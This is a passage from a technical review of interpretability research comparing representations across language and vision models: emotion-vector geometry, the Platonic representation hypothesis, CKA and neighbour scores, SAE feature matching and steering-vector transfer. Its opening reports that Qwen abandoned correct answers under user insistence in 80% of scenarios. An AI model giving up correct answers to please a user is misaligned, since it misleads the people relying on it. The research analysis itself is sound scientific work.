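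The instruction-tuned versions of five of the models, from the Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Mistral series, agreed at 0.74 to 0.92. The two Llama models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed most closely. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 agreed at 0.81 although they behave very differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in 80% of the scenarios and Llama did so in 20%.

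These correlations are high, but rough agreement about which emotions are pleasant could produce much of them. Suppose two models both place every mixed pair (one pleasant emotion and one unpleasant) further apart than any other pair, but otherwise order the pairs at random. If half of the pairs are mixed, the rank correlation is 0.75. Without "neutral" and "reflective", Jeong's set has about eight pleasant and eleven unpleasant emotions, so 88 of the 171 pairs are mixed. A correlation near 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that two models agree on how "afraid" differs from "nervous" or "sad". Repeating the comparison with only the unpleasant emotions would test whether they agree on such differences.

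Matching tables also don't mean the vectors play the same role. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation. For a given emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, yet the two sets had very similar tables of distances. A researcher comparing tables therefore couldn't tell which set another model's vectors correspond to.

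### The model that agreed with none of the others

The base version of the sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, agreed with every other model at only about 0.20, and even with its own instruction-tuned version at 0.19. Jeong attributes this to extreme anisotropy, meaning that the model's activations nearly all point in one direction. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between activations for twenty unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average was 0.997 in the base version of Gemma, or an angle of about 4 degrees, and ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 in the five other families.

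High anisotropy alone doesn't necessarily make the table unreliable, because subtracting the mean over all emotions removes a direction that every text shares. But the subtraction can leave very little. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.997 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.997), or about 0.077, so even small errors in the activations can change the distances between emotions.

Correcting the table by subtracting a baseline for each model and dividing by the spread, as Jeong did in a pilot analysis, can't change ρ because it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. A correction would have to act on the vectors, for example by removing the dominant directions before computing the distances. Jeong recommends reporting the anisotropy next to each correlation and treating comparisons as unreliable when the anisotropy exceeds about 0.95.

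Jeong suggests that the base version of Gemma lacks an organised representation of emotions and that instruction tuning mostly supplies one. The tuned version agreed with the five other families at 0.53 to 0.63. This evidence comes from only one model, and the number format may have affected the result. Jeong ran all the models in fp16, a 16-bit format, and the base version of Gemma produced invalid values from about the twelfth of its 26 layers onward. Jeong took the vectors from layer 9, before that point, but acknowledges that the anisotropy could still be partly an artefact. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, also got invalid values from the much larger Gemma 2 27B in fp16 and switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range.

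### Reading, writing and rounding

Jeong analysed two models in several ways, and these results matter most for method. In the reading condition, the model processes the given passages, as before. In the writing condition, it writes its own stories about each emotion, and Jeong takes the activation halfway through each story. The table shows how well the distance tables agree when various parts of the procedure change.

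| What differs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing, both in fp16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the writing method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing in fp16 or in INT8 | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading in fp16 or writing in INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

In Mistral, the arrangement of emotions while the model reads is almost unrelated to the arrangement while it writes. If the reading and writing procedures measured the same thing, their results should agree at least as well as those from two different models. Jeong's five model families agreed at 0.74 or more because the procedure was otherwise the same.

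Jeong's reading and writing measurements also differed in method. For reading, Jeong used the last token and the layer that best separated the emotions, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. For writing, the measurement used a token in the middle of the story and the middle layer, and subtracted the mean for neutral stories. Any of these differences could have lowered the agreement.

The second row shows how much such settings might matter. Both versions of the writing method ran in fp16 but differed in eight settings, including the prompts, the layer and the token. (One passage of the preprint lists one of these runs as INT8, but then this row would be the same comparison as the precision row below it, and the two rows have different numbers.) One version used five prompts with ten stories each, and the other used one prompt and one randomly sampled story. With a single story per emotion,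 much of the vector could reflect that story's plot, so two runs might disagree even with identical settings. Repeating the same version with new random stories would show how much of the disagreement comes from the settings.

INT8 rounds a model's numbers to 8 bits to save memory. This can change the vectors directly, and it can also change the story the model writes, because one different token early on can change what follows. Jeong's comparison can't separate the two effects. Hollowell ran the same stories through Gemma 2 27B in bfloat16 and in a 32-bit format and got almost identical vectors, with an average cosine above 0.9999. INT8 is much coarser, so it would be useful to run fixed passages through a model in both fp16 and INT8.

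Combining changes doesn't always reduce agreement further. In Mistral, reading in fp16 agreed better with writing in INT8 (0.409) than with writing in fp16 (0.091). Jeong concludes that a single correlation between two published studies can't show which difference between them matters.

### Who wrote the stories

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Researchers can use principal component analysis to check whether a model's emotion vectors have the same structure. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on the first component in Claude correlated with valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this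 as a sanity check, since they would expect similar structure even from a simple embedding model applied to their stories.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each then read both sets of stories. This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the texts. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings in any layer.

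| Model that reads | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared clearly in all four combinations of writing and reading model. How clearly arousal appeared depended on which model had written the stories and hardly at all on which model read them. It may not have appeared at all with the Apertus stories. With 171 emotions, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically within 0.08 of zero, and the largest of 40 such correlations, one per layer, could easily be about 0.2. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues about intensity, but they haven't analysed the texts. A researcher who had used only the Apertus stories would probably have concluded that neither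 model represents arousal.

The models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus, the correlation stayed near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, passing 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and then fell sharply. On the Apertus stories, it was close to zero by layer 18. But the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little as the correlation fell, so Gemma probably still represented valence in those layers. Valence may have stopped being the direction of greatest variation, in which case the first component would no longer capture it.

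Hollowell followed Anthropic's procedure most closely, generating 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and running them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model without instruction tuning. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the correlation reached that level only in late layers and with the full set of emotions.

Hollowell also looked at the model's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before taking any context into account. Their correlation was already 0.48 with valence, but only 0.18 with arousal. Much of the agreement about valence could therefore come from which words tend to appear together, something any model trained on ordinary text would learn.

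### What shared texts do to the agreement

When several models read the same stories, their emotion vectors can agree because of something in the stories other than the emotions. If the passages for "afraid" and "desperate" both take place at night, every model that represents darkness will place these emotions closer together. The problem is worse with few texts. Jeong reports several passages per emotion in one place and 21 passages in another. If there was only one passage per emotion, the results in the tables could reflect the individual passages as much as the 21 emotions.

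A table of distances computed from word counts in the same texts would help to measure this effect. If two models' tables have a correlation of r, and each has a correlation of s with the word-count table, then the agreement that remains after accounting for word counts is the partial correlation

(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

Suppose r is 0.80. If s is 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.76, so the texts' vocabulary explains little of the agreement. If s is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.28. Word counts would miss subtler similarities, such as the plots that a particular model tends to write.

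Hollowell defends using stories from one source because, if each model wrote its own, a difference between models could come from the stories instead of from how the models represent emotions. This is a good argument when a study finds a difference, but sharing stories makes agreement less informative. Agreement between models that read different stories by different writers would be better evidence that they arrange the emotions in the same way. Comparing Apertus and Gemma, each on its own stories, comes closer to this, and valence still correlated with human ratings at 0.72 and 0.83.

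A shared procedure can have a similar effect. All of these studies average activations over texts, remove some common component and compare what is left. Jeong's comparison of reading with writing is valuable because it changes the procedure, though it changes several parts at once.

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for SAE features using scenes they wrote by hand, rather than using model-written stories and averaged vectors. They argue that when a model writes the examples, its biases determine what each emotion looks like. They steered two models with the features and had five other language models judge which of 27 emotions the resulting text expressed. Steering succeeded for all 27 in Llama 3.1 8B and for 23 in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, however, joy and adoration appeared only when they steered with several features at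 once. A search that pairs single features across models could miss those two emotions even if both models can express them.

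## If whole representations converge, does that vouch for a single feature?

The emotion studies compared models by how they arrange a small set of concepts. Researchers can compare whole layers the same way, using any set of inputs, without features or labels. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues from such comparisons that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even when some learn only from text and others only from images. If so, we might expect a feature found in one model to exist in the others too.

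### The hypothesis and its evidence

The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, images and texts are shadows of a single world, and models that learn from enough of either arrive at the same statistical model of that world. Huh and colleagues expect this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to find the best one.

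Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that did well on more image-classification tasks also arranged the photographs more similarly to one another. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the pictures, the language model processed the captions, and the score measured how similarly the two arranged the 1,024 items. For each pair of models, the researchers reported the best score among all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

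Huh and colleagues also prove that certain idealised learners must converge if every event in the world has exactly one picture and one text, and neither loses any information. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a similar theorem for models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another. Real captions leave a lot out, though, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture.

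### Two scores for a pair of layers

Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items whose vectors are closest to its own in model A, and N_B(i) the same for model B. With n items, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Two unrelated models still share some neighbours by chance. With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours per item, each of an item's neighbours in model A has a 10 in 999 chance of also being a neighbour in model B, so the expected score is about 0.01. In general, the chance level for n items and k neighbours is k/(n − 1). The best score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level here, but it means the models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average.

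The other common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. For each model, we make a table of the dot products between all the items' vectors, then centre it by subtracting the mean of each row and column and adding back the overall mean. If K and L are the two centred tables, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 when one model's vectors are a rotated, uniformly rescaled or shifted copy of the other's. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. They preferred to count neighbours because it may not matter exactly how dissimilar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

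### What remains after shuffling the captions

Larger models can score higher for reasons that have nothing to do with what they represent, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. One reason is width. If we pair the pictures with random captions, the average CKA is

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

according to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Here P is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is 100 if its activations vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along any others. With 1,024 items, two such layers would reach a CKA of about 0.10 by chance, and two layers with 500 effective dimensions would reach 0.49. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

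The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to take the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items for one model, in the same way for all its layers, and finding the best score again. They repeat this many times and take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

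max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. Their result weakens the evidence for the original hypothesis but doesn't contradict it, since models with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

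### Agreement in a denser collection

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only a few cars, they can be the nearest neighbours of another car in both models because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose in a vision model and captions about the same make in a language model, so the two sets would differ even though both are reasonable.

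To test this, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. The table gives the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an open language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Items to search | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

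Pairs of models for the same medium, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so models can agree even when the search covers millions of items. A score of 0.008 is more than 10,000 times the chance level, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

When they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score hardly changed with the size of the collection. Ten of 1,024 items is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration seems to concern fairly broad groups of items.

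Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions leave out details that the vision model uses, using machine-written captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length at first, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that plateau, cross-modal CKA reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models. The rank correlation between tables of distances, the measure used for emotions, reached only 51 to 58%. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and just three of them accounted for 80% of its weight here.

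They also questioned the trend itself. Among 55 language models, the recent ones that did better on reasoning tests agreed less with DINOv2 than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two tests of language modelling and common sense.

### Cleaner captions bring the trend back

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions caused much of this apparent saturation. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, on several collections of pictures. For each collection, they correlated the neighbour score with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

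| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and written by a model | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.66 on DOCCI was the same after calibration. Shortening the captions barely lowered it, so Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions have to be clean and informative rather than long. The two collections also contain different pictures, which may have contributed to the difference between them. With 21 models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia. This is good evidence of a trend on DOCCI, but weak evidence that it is stronger there than on Wikipedia. Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

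Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 with each other on DOCCI and on COCO, higher than CLIP's image and text encoders did. Models for the same medium scored about 0.5. On the Wikipedia items, about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between media, although the language models' activations have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

The main experiments again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They therefore support a trend in broad agreement between vision and language models, but they don't explain why agreement drops in denser collections.

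### Which kind of sameness?

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test different kinds of sameness. Two models might have the same distances between all items up to a common scale, which perfect CKA requires. They might instead share only the order of all the distances, or only each item's k nearest neighbours. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse.

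Models can fail the first condition while meeting the other two. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two idealised models learn from the same data with different losses. If D is a squared distance in the first model, the second model's is

2(1 − exp(−D/(2t)))

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Their order is the same, so every item keeps its neighbours, but CKA falls below 1. A low CKA is therefore compatible with complete agreement about which items are most similar. Trained networks didn't follow all of the theory's predictions, so we can't assume that this explains the results for real models.

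They also found a problem with calibrating the best score over all layers, since the score and the threshold can come from different layers. Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40, with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.50, with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, which reverses the order. If the larger model's 0.50 came from layers with a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would have given about 0.44. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best score turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction. So it is still unclear whether models converge on distances as well as neighbours.

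### A high score without the feature

None of these scores measures individual features, so a score can be nearly perfect even when one model lacks a feature that the other has. Suppose we run 1,000 texts through two models, and ten of the texts are about fear. The first model's activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1, and none of them tracks fear. The second model has exactly the same activations plus a separate fear direction, which has a value of 5 on the ten texts about fear and 0 on the others.

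The variance of the fear direction is 25 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.25. When directions are uncorrelated, each contributes to CKA in proportion to its squared variance, so

CKA = √(100 / (100 + 0.25²)) ≈ 0.9997

The neighbour score is also close to 1. The extra direction changes only distances between a fearful text and another text. If the ten fearful texts are otherwise typical, they make up about 1% of the neighbours of the other 990, so at least 99% of those neighbours are the same in both models. Even if the ten fearful texts had entirely different neighbours in each model, the average score would be about 0.98.

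Real features are often this rare, and the results from Koepke and Herbst suggest that a few broad directions account for much of the measured agreement. A high score is therefore better evidence of a counterpart for a feature that fires often and separates broad groups, such as "animal", than for "fear of heights". Using many texts about fear and many about related emotions would make the comparison more sensitive, but it would still give a score for the whole layer.

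If CKA were exactly 1, one set of vectors would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, so any direction in one model would have a counterpart in the other with proportional values on the tested inputs. But the second model's SAE might not learn a feature along that direction. CKA also doesn't use labels, so it can't show whether the feature's label is right.

### A shared feature with a low score

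Now suppose both models have the same fear direction, with a value of 5 on the same ten texts, but their other 100 directions are unrelated. Those directions might track the topic of a text in one model and its grammar in the other. The correlation between the two fear directions is 1, so feature matching would find a perfect pair. But CKA would be about 0.1, which is the chance level for layers with 100 effective dimensions and 1,000 texts, and the shared feature would add less than 0.001 to it. The neighbour score would be at most about 0.02, because the ten fearful texts are 1% of the collection.

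| | CKA | Neighbour score | Best match for the fear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fear direction is missing | 0.9997 | at least about 0.98 | correlation 0 |
| Only the fear direction is shared | about 0.1 | at most about 0.02 | correlation 1 |

A drop in a layer's score is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature has no counterpart. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA could both have a feature for cars even though an item's ten nearest neighbours, out of 15 million items, are rarely the same in both models. To find out, we would have to compare the car features themselves on matching pictures and captions.

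### Carrying one word between models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closer to testing individual concepts. For each word, they compute the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector that the model uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how small changes in the layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the arrangement of 1,456 words in late layers agreed with an average CKA of 0.78, in a version of CKA where chance is zero. Shuffling the words reduced this to 0.002. Comparing the output vectors u alone gave 0.64, which means that much of the agreement was present without the effect of the layers in between.

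Murphy and Brostow then fitted a single rotation between two models on some words and tested it on others. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that accepts images, and added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL-2B then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. The experiment tests a prediction about one pair of concepts, which a score for the whole layer can't provide.

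Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, and this training could have created the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 class names, leaving out the test classes and closely related ones. A rotated word direction still raised the score of its own class above almost all others, which is good evidence that the correspondence doesn't depend on paired training.

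The method gives every word a direction by definition, even if the model has no separate feature for the concept. It also selects directions by their effect on the output, so the "elephant" direction might not track elephants in the input. If an SAE feature labelled "elephant" points the same way, the rotation could help find its counterpart in another model, but researchers would still have to test the label in both models.

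## Do matching features do the same work in the model?

Two SAE features can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different inputs, because their encoder rows can differ. Suppose two dictionaries for an image model both contain the direction the model uses for fur, but the feature fires on every part of a dog in one dictionary and only around the ears in the other. A search based on directions would pair the two features, since their decoder cosine is 1. But removing the first would remove the fur signal from the whole dog, while removing the second would remove it only around the ears.

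### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often matched features have the same effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP's image encoder. These encoders cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from every vector in a layer, let the later layers run, and recorded how the encoder's output changed. Starting again from the unedited activations, Li then removed the feature's match, which Hungarian matching had found in an SAE trained from another seed. If δ is the change from removing the feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

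ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over the same images. The error is 0 if the two changes are identical and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. This is fairly lenient. A match that changes the output in the right way but only half as strongly still passes.

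Li set this pass mark before measuring three settings. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each sampled feature to one feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs. The third column below shows the number of strong matches, which are pairs whose decoder directions and encoder rows both have cosine similarities above 0.7.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
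|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

All the passing pairs were strong matches, but many strong matches failed, including 41% of those in layer 6. Counting strong matches therefore overstates how many features do the same thing in both dictionaries. The differences between settings mostly follow the number of strong matches and don't depend much on the pass mark. Halving or doubling the allowed error would still leave layer 6 far behind layer 11. For example, an allowed error of 0.5 gives 16% for layer 6 of DINOv2 and 75% for layer 11.

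Almost no control pairs passed. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. With SAEs trained on random noise that had the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. After seeing the main results, Li also shuffled the matches between trained features, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. The shuffled control shows that two arbitrary features rarely pass, so the pass mark isn't too easy, but it can't show why the real matches do better.

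Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows between features. Each pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed. This is an extreme version of the fur example.

A feature could also fail because the second SAE splits it into several narrower ones. To test this, Li replaced the single match with a group of up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. In DINOv2, the weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in layer 11, so splitting explains few of the failures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that don't reappear in other dictionaries often still lie in a subspace those dictionaries cover. In these image models, at least, having suitable directions doesn't seem to be enough to pass Li's test, perhaps because the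 second SAE's features fire at the wrong strengths.

### A cheaper check at the edited layer

The output test has to run the later layers for every feature. Li later added a check that compares what the two features contribute at the edited layer itself. On one patch, the first feature contributes its activation z times its direction d, and the match contributes z′d′. Both directions have length 1, so the squared distance between the contributions is

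‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z′² + z² − 2zz′(d · d′)

Adding this up over all patches and dividing by the sum of z² gives the layer error:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine. The number ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, so it is 1 if they fire on the same patches in the same proportions. The ratio r divides the length of the match's list by the length of the first feature's. These are three examples with r = 1, again with a pass mark of 0.25:

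| Decoder cosine c | Activity agreement ρ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 | fails |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.16 | passes |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | fails |

The last pair has identical directions but fails because its features fire on somewhat different patches. For a given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − c²ρ², which occurs when r = cρ. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two features fire in exactly the same pattern. Features that pass the usual cutoff for a match are clearly related but not necessarily interchangeable.

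The layer check disagreed with the output test on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines, which Li had fixed in advance, disagreed with it on 57 to 86. Li devised the layer check after seeing the results, so its performance on new data matters more. On a second sample of features from the same SAEs and on new images, the layer check disagreed with the output test on 32 to 38 pairs, compared with 58 to 63 for the cosine rule.

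The cosine rule was still right about 97% of the time. Li had planned to show that the output test's results on different images agree with each other clearly more often than they agree with this rule. That was true in only one setting, by a margin of a single pair, and in no setting on new images. So for most pairs, high cosines for both the direction and the encoder row are good evidence of a similar effect.

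Only one of the encoder's twelve blocks comes after layer 11, so we would expect a check there to predict the output well. The rank correlation between layer error and output error was 0.98 at layer 11 and 0.86 at layer 6, which has six blocks after it. The later blocks can also turn a small difference into a large one. Li took eight pairs on which the layer check and the output test had consistently disagreed and measured them on a third set of images. The tests still disagreed on one pair, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The layer check takes about a hundredth of the time at layer 6, so it makes sense to screen pairs with it and run the output test on the ones that matter.

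### Different directions, similar effects

The later layers can also hide a difference between features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the output depends only on the first. One dictionary has a feature with direction (1, 0). A second dictionary has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) that fires on the same inputs, 1.67 times as strongly. Removing either feature lowers the first neuron by the same amount, so the output error is 0. But their decoder cosine is only 0.6, and their layer error is 1.78. Two dictionaries could therefore have very different decoder directions and still contain features that have the same effect on the output.

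*PhysSAE* claims something similar for networks that solve physics equations. For each physical quantity, such as the gradient in a heat equation, the researchers removed the feature that correlated with it most strongly. They then measured what share of the grid of positions and times contained 80% of the resulting change. For the heat equation, this share averaged 17%, compared with 70% when they removed principal components. They conclude that the effects stay localised even though the dictionaries differ greatly between seeds.

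The experiment doesn't quite test this claim, because it measured how stable the localisation was across seeds of the physics network and didn't compare the effects of matched features from different SAEs. The text reports a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. (These may also include differences between physical quantities.)

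A more basic problem is that the output of these networks is a linear function of the layer the researchers edited. Removing a feature therefore changes the output at each point by a constant times the feature's activation there. The change is localised whenever the feature is active only in a small region, which the sparsity penalty already encourages. The researchers did compare the chosen features with others of similar average activation. By their own definition, the chosen features were more localised for only two of the six equations, although the researchers interpreted the sign the opposite way. The results do show that SAEs find localised features in these networks. Applying the output test to matched features would show whether different dictionaries contain features with the same effects.

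### Carrying a steering vector into another model

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between the activation spaces of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to carry steering vectors from one model to another. They fitted the maps on neutral text rather than on text about the concepts they wanted to test. In each model, they computed difference-of-means vectors for positive sentiment and for truthfulness. They then steered a target model with its own vector and with one mapped from another model. To compare the two fairly, they chose strengths at which both vectors changed the target's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

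The carried steering vector had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own. Sadeghi and Becker also carried over probe directions, which detect a concept instead of causing it. These kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, and they did better than the steering vectors in 11 of 12 cases. So the directions that detect a concept seem to match across models better than the directions that produce it. The evidence is tentative, because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, which could explain part of the steering vectors' loss of effect.

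The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering, even within one model. Suppose one neuron carries a concept plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the noise and detects the concept perfectly. But the concept changes only the first neuron, so the difference of means between inputs with and without the concept is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second neuron, which the concept doesn't affect. In the three language models, steering with the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. A feature that detects the same concept in two models may therefore be a poor way to control either of them.

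Murphy and Brostow tested vectors for single words, including their effects on other words. A vector that makes a model more likely to write "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". They rotated the vectors for 300 words from one language model into another and compared their effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the second model's own vectors. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. When they shuffled the words used to fit the rotation, it was zero or slightly below. Agreement across this many words is much stronger evidence that the vectors do the same work in both models than a rise in the target word's probability alone.

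The effects can also be specific to one part of an image. Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen3-VL a picture made of two dog photographs and added a carried vector to only one half. The model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% for the model's own vector. However, vectors carried between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own. About two thirds of the rise in a class's score also appeared in closely related classes, so the rotation mostly carried over the broader category.

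Other studies also find that vectors transfer only partly from one model to another. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors computed in the model itself usually steered it better than vectors translated from another model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that transferred vectors could make a model answer in another language, but they worked well only for some languages, generally the more common ones. Vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well.

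The similarity between two directions only roughly predicts whether a steering effect will transfer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) computed separate steering vectors for images and text in models that generate both. The cosine similarity between the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well steering transferred.

### Does the model need the feature?

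Two removals can have the same effect even if that effect is unimportant. Li's output error is measured relative to the size of the first change, so a pair can pass even if both changes are tiny. The weakest features in the layer 6 test changed the output by only about 0.13% of its length. Matching effects also don't show whether the model needs the feature to produce the output that the label describes.

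Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single token, because their labels are easy to check. They removed each feature and measured the model's score for its token. In 178 of 208 layers, across several models and types of SAE, the score fell significantly more than when they removed control features of similar strength. Removing features from late layers lowered the token's score most, while removing them from early layers disrupted the following layers more.

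A significant drop doesn't mean that the model depends on the feature. Cho and colleagues also ranked the tokens that each layer's activations favour and checked whether the feature's token stayed within about twice its earlier rank. The token stayed within that range for 96 to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62 to 71% of features from the GemmaScope SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models. But the language models differed as well as the SAEs.

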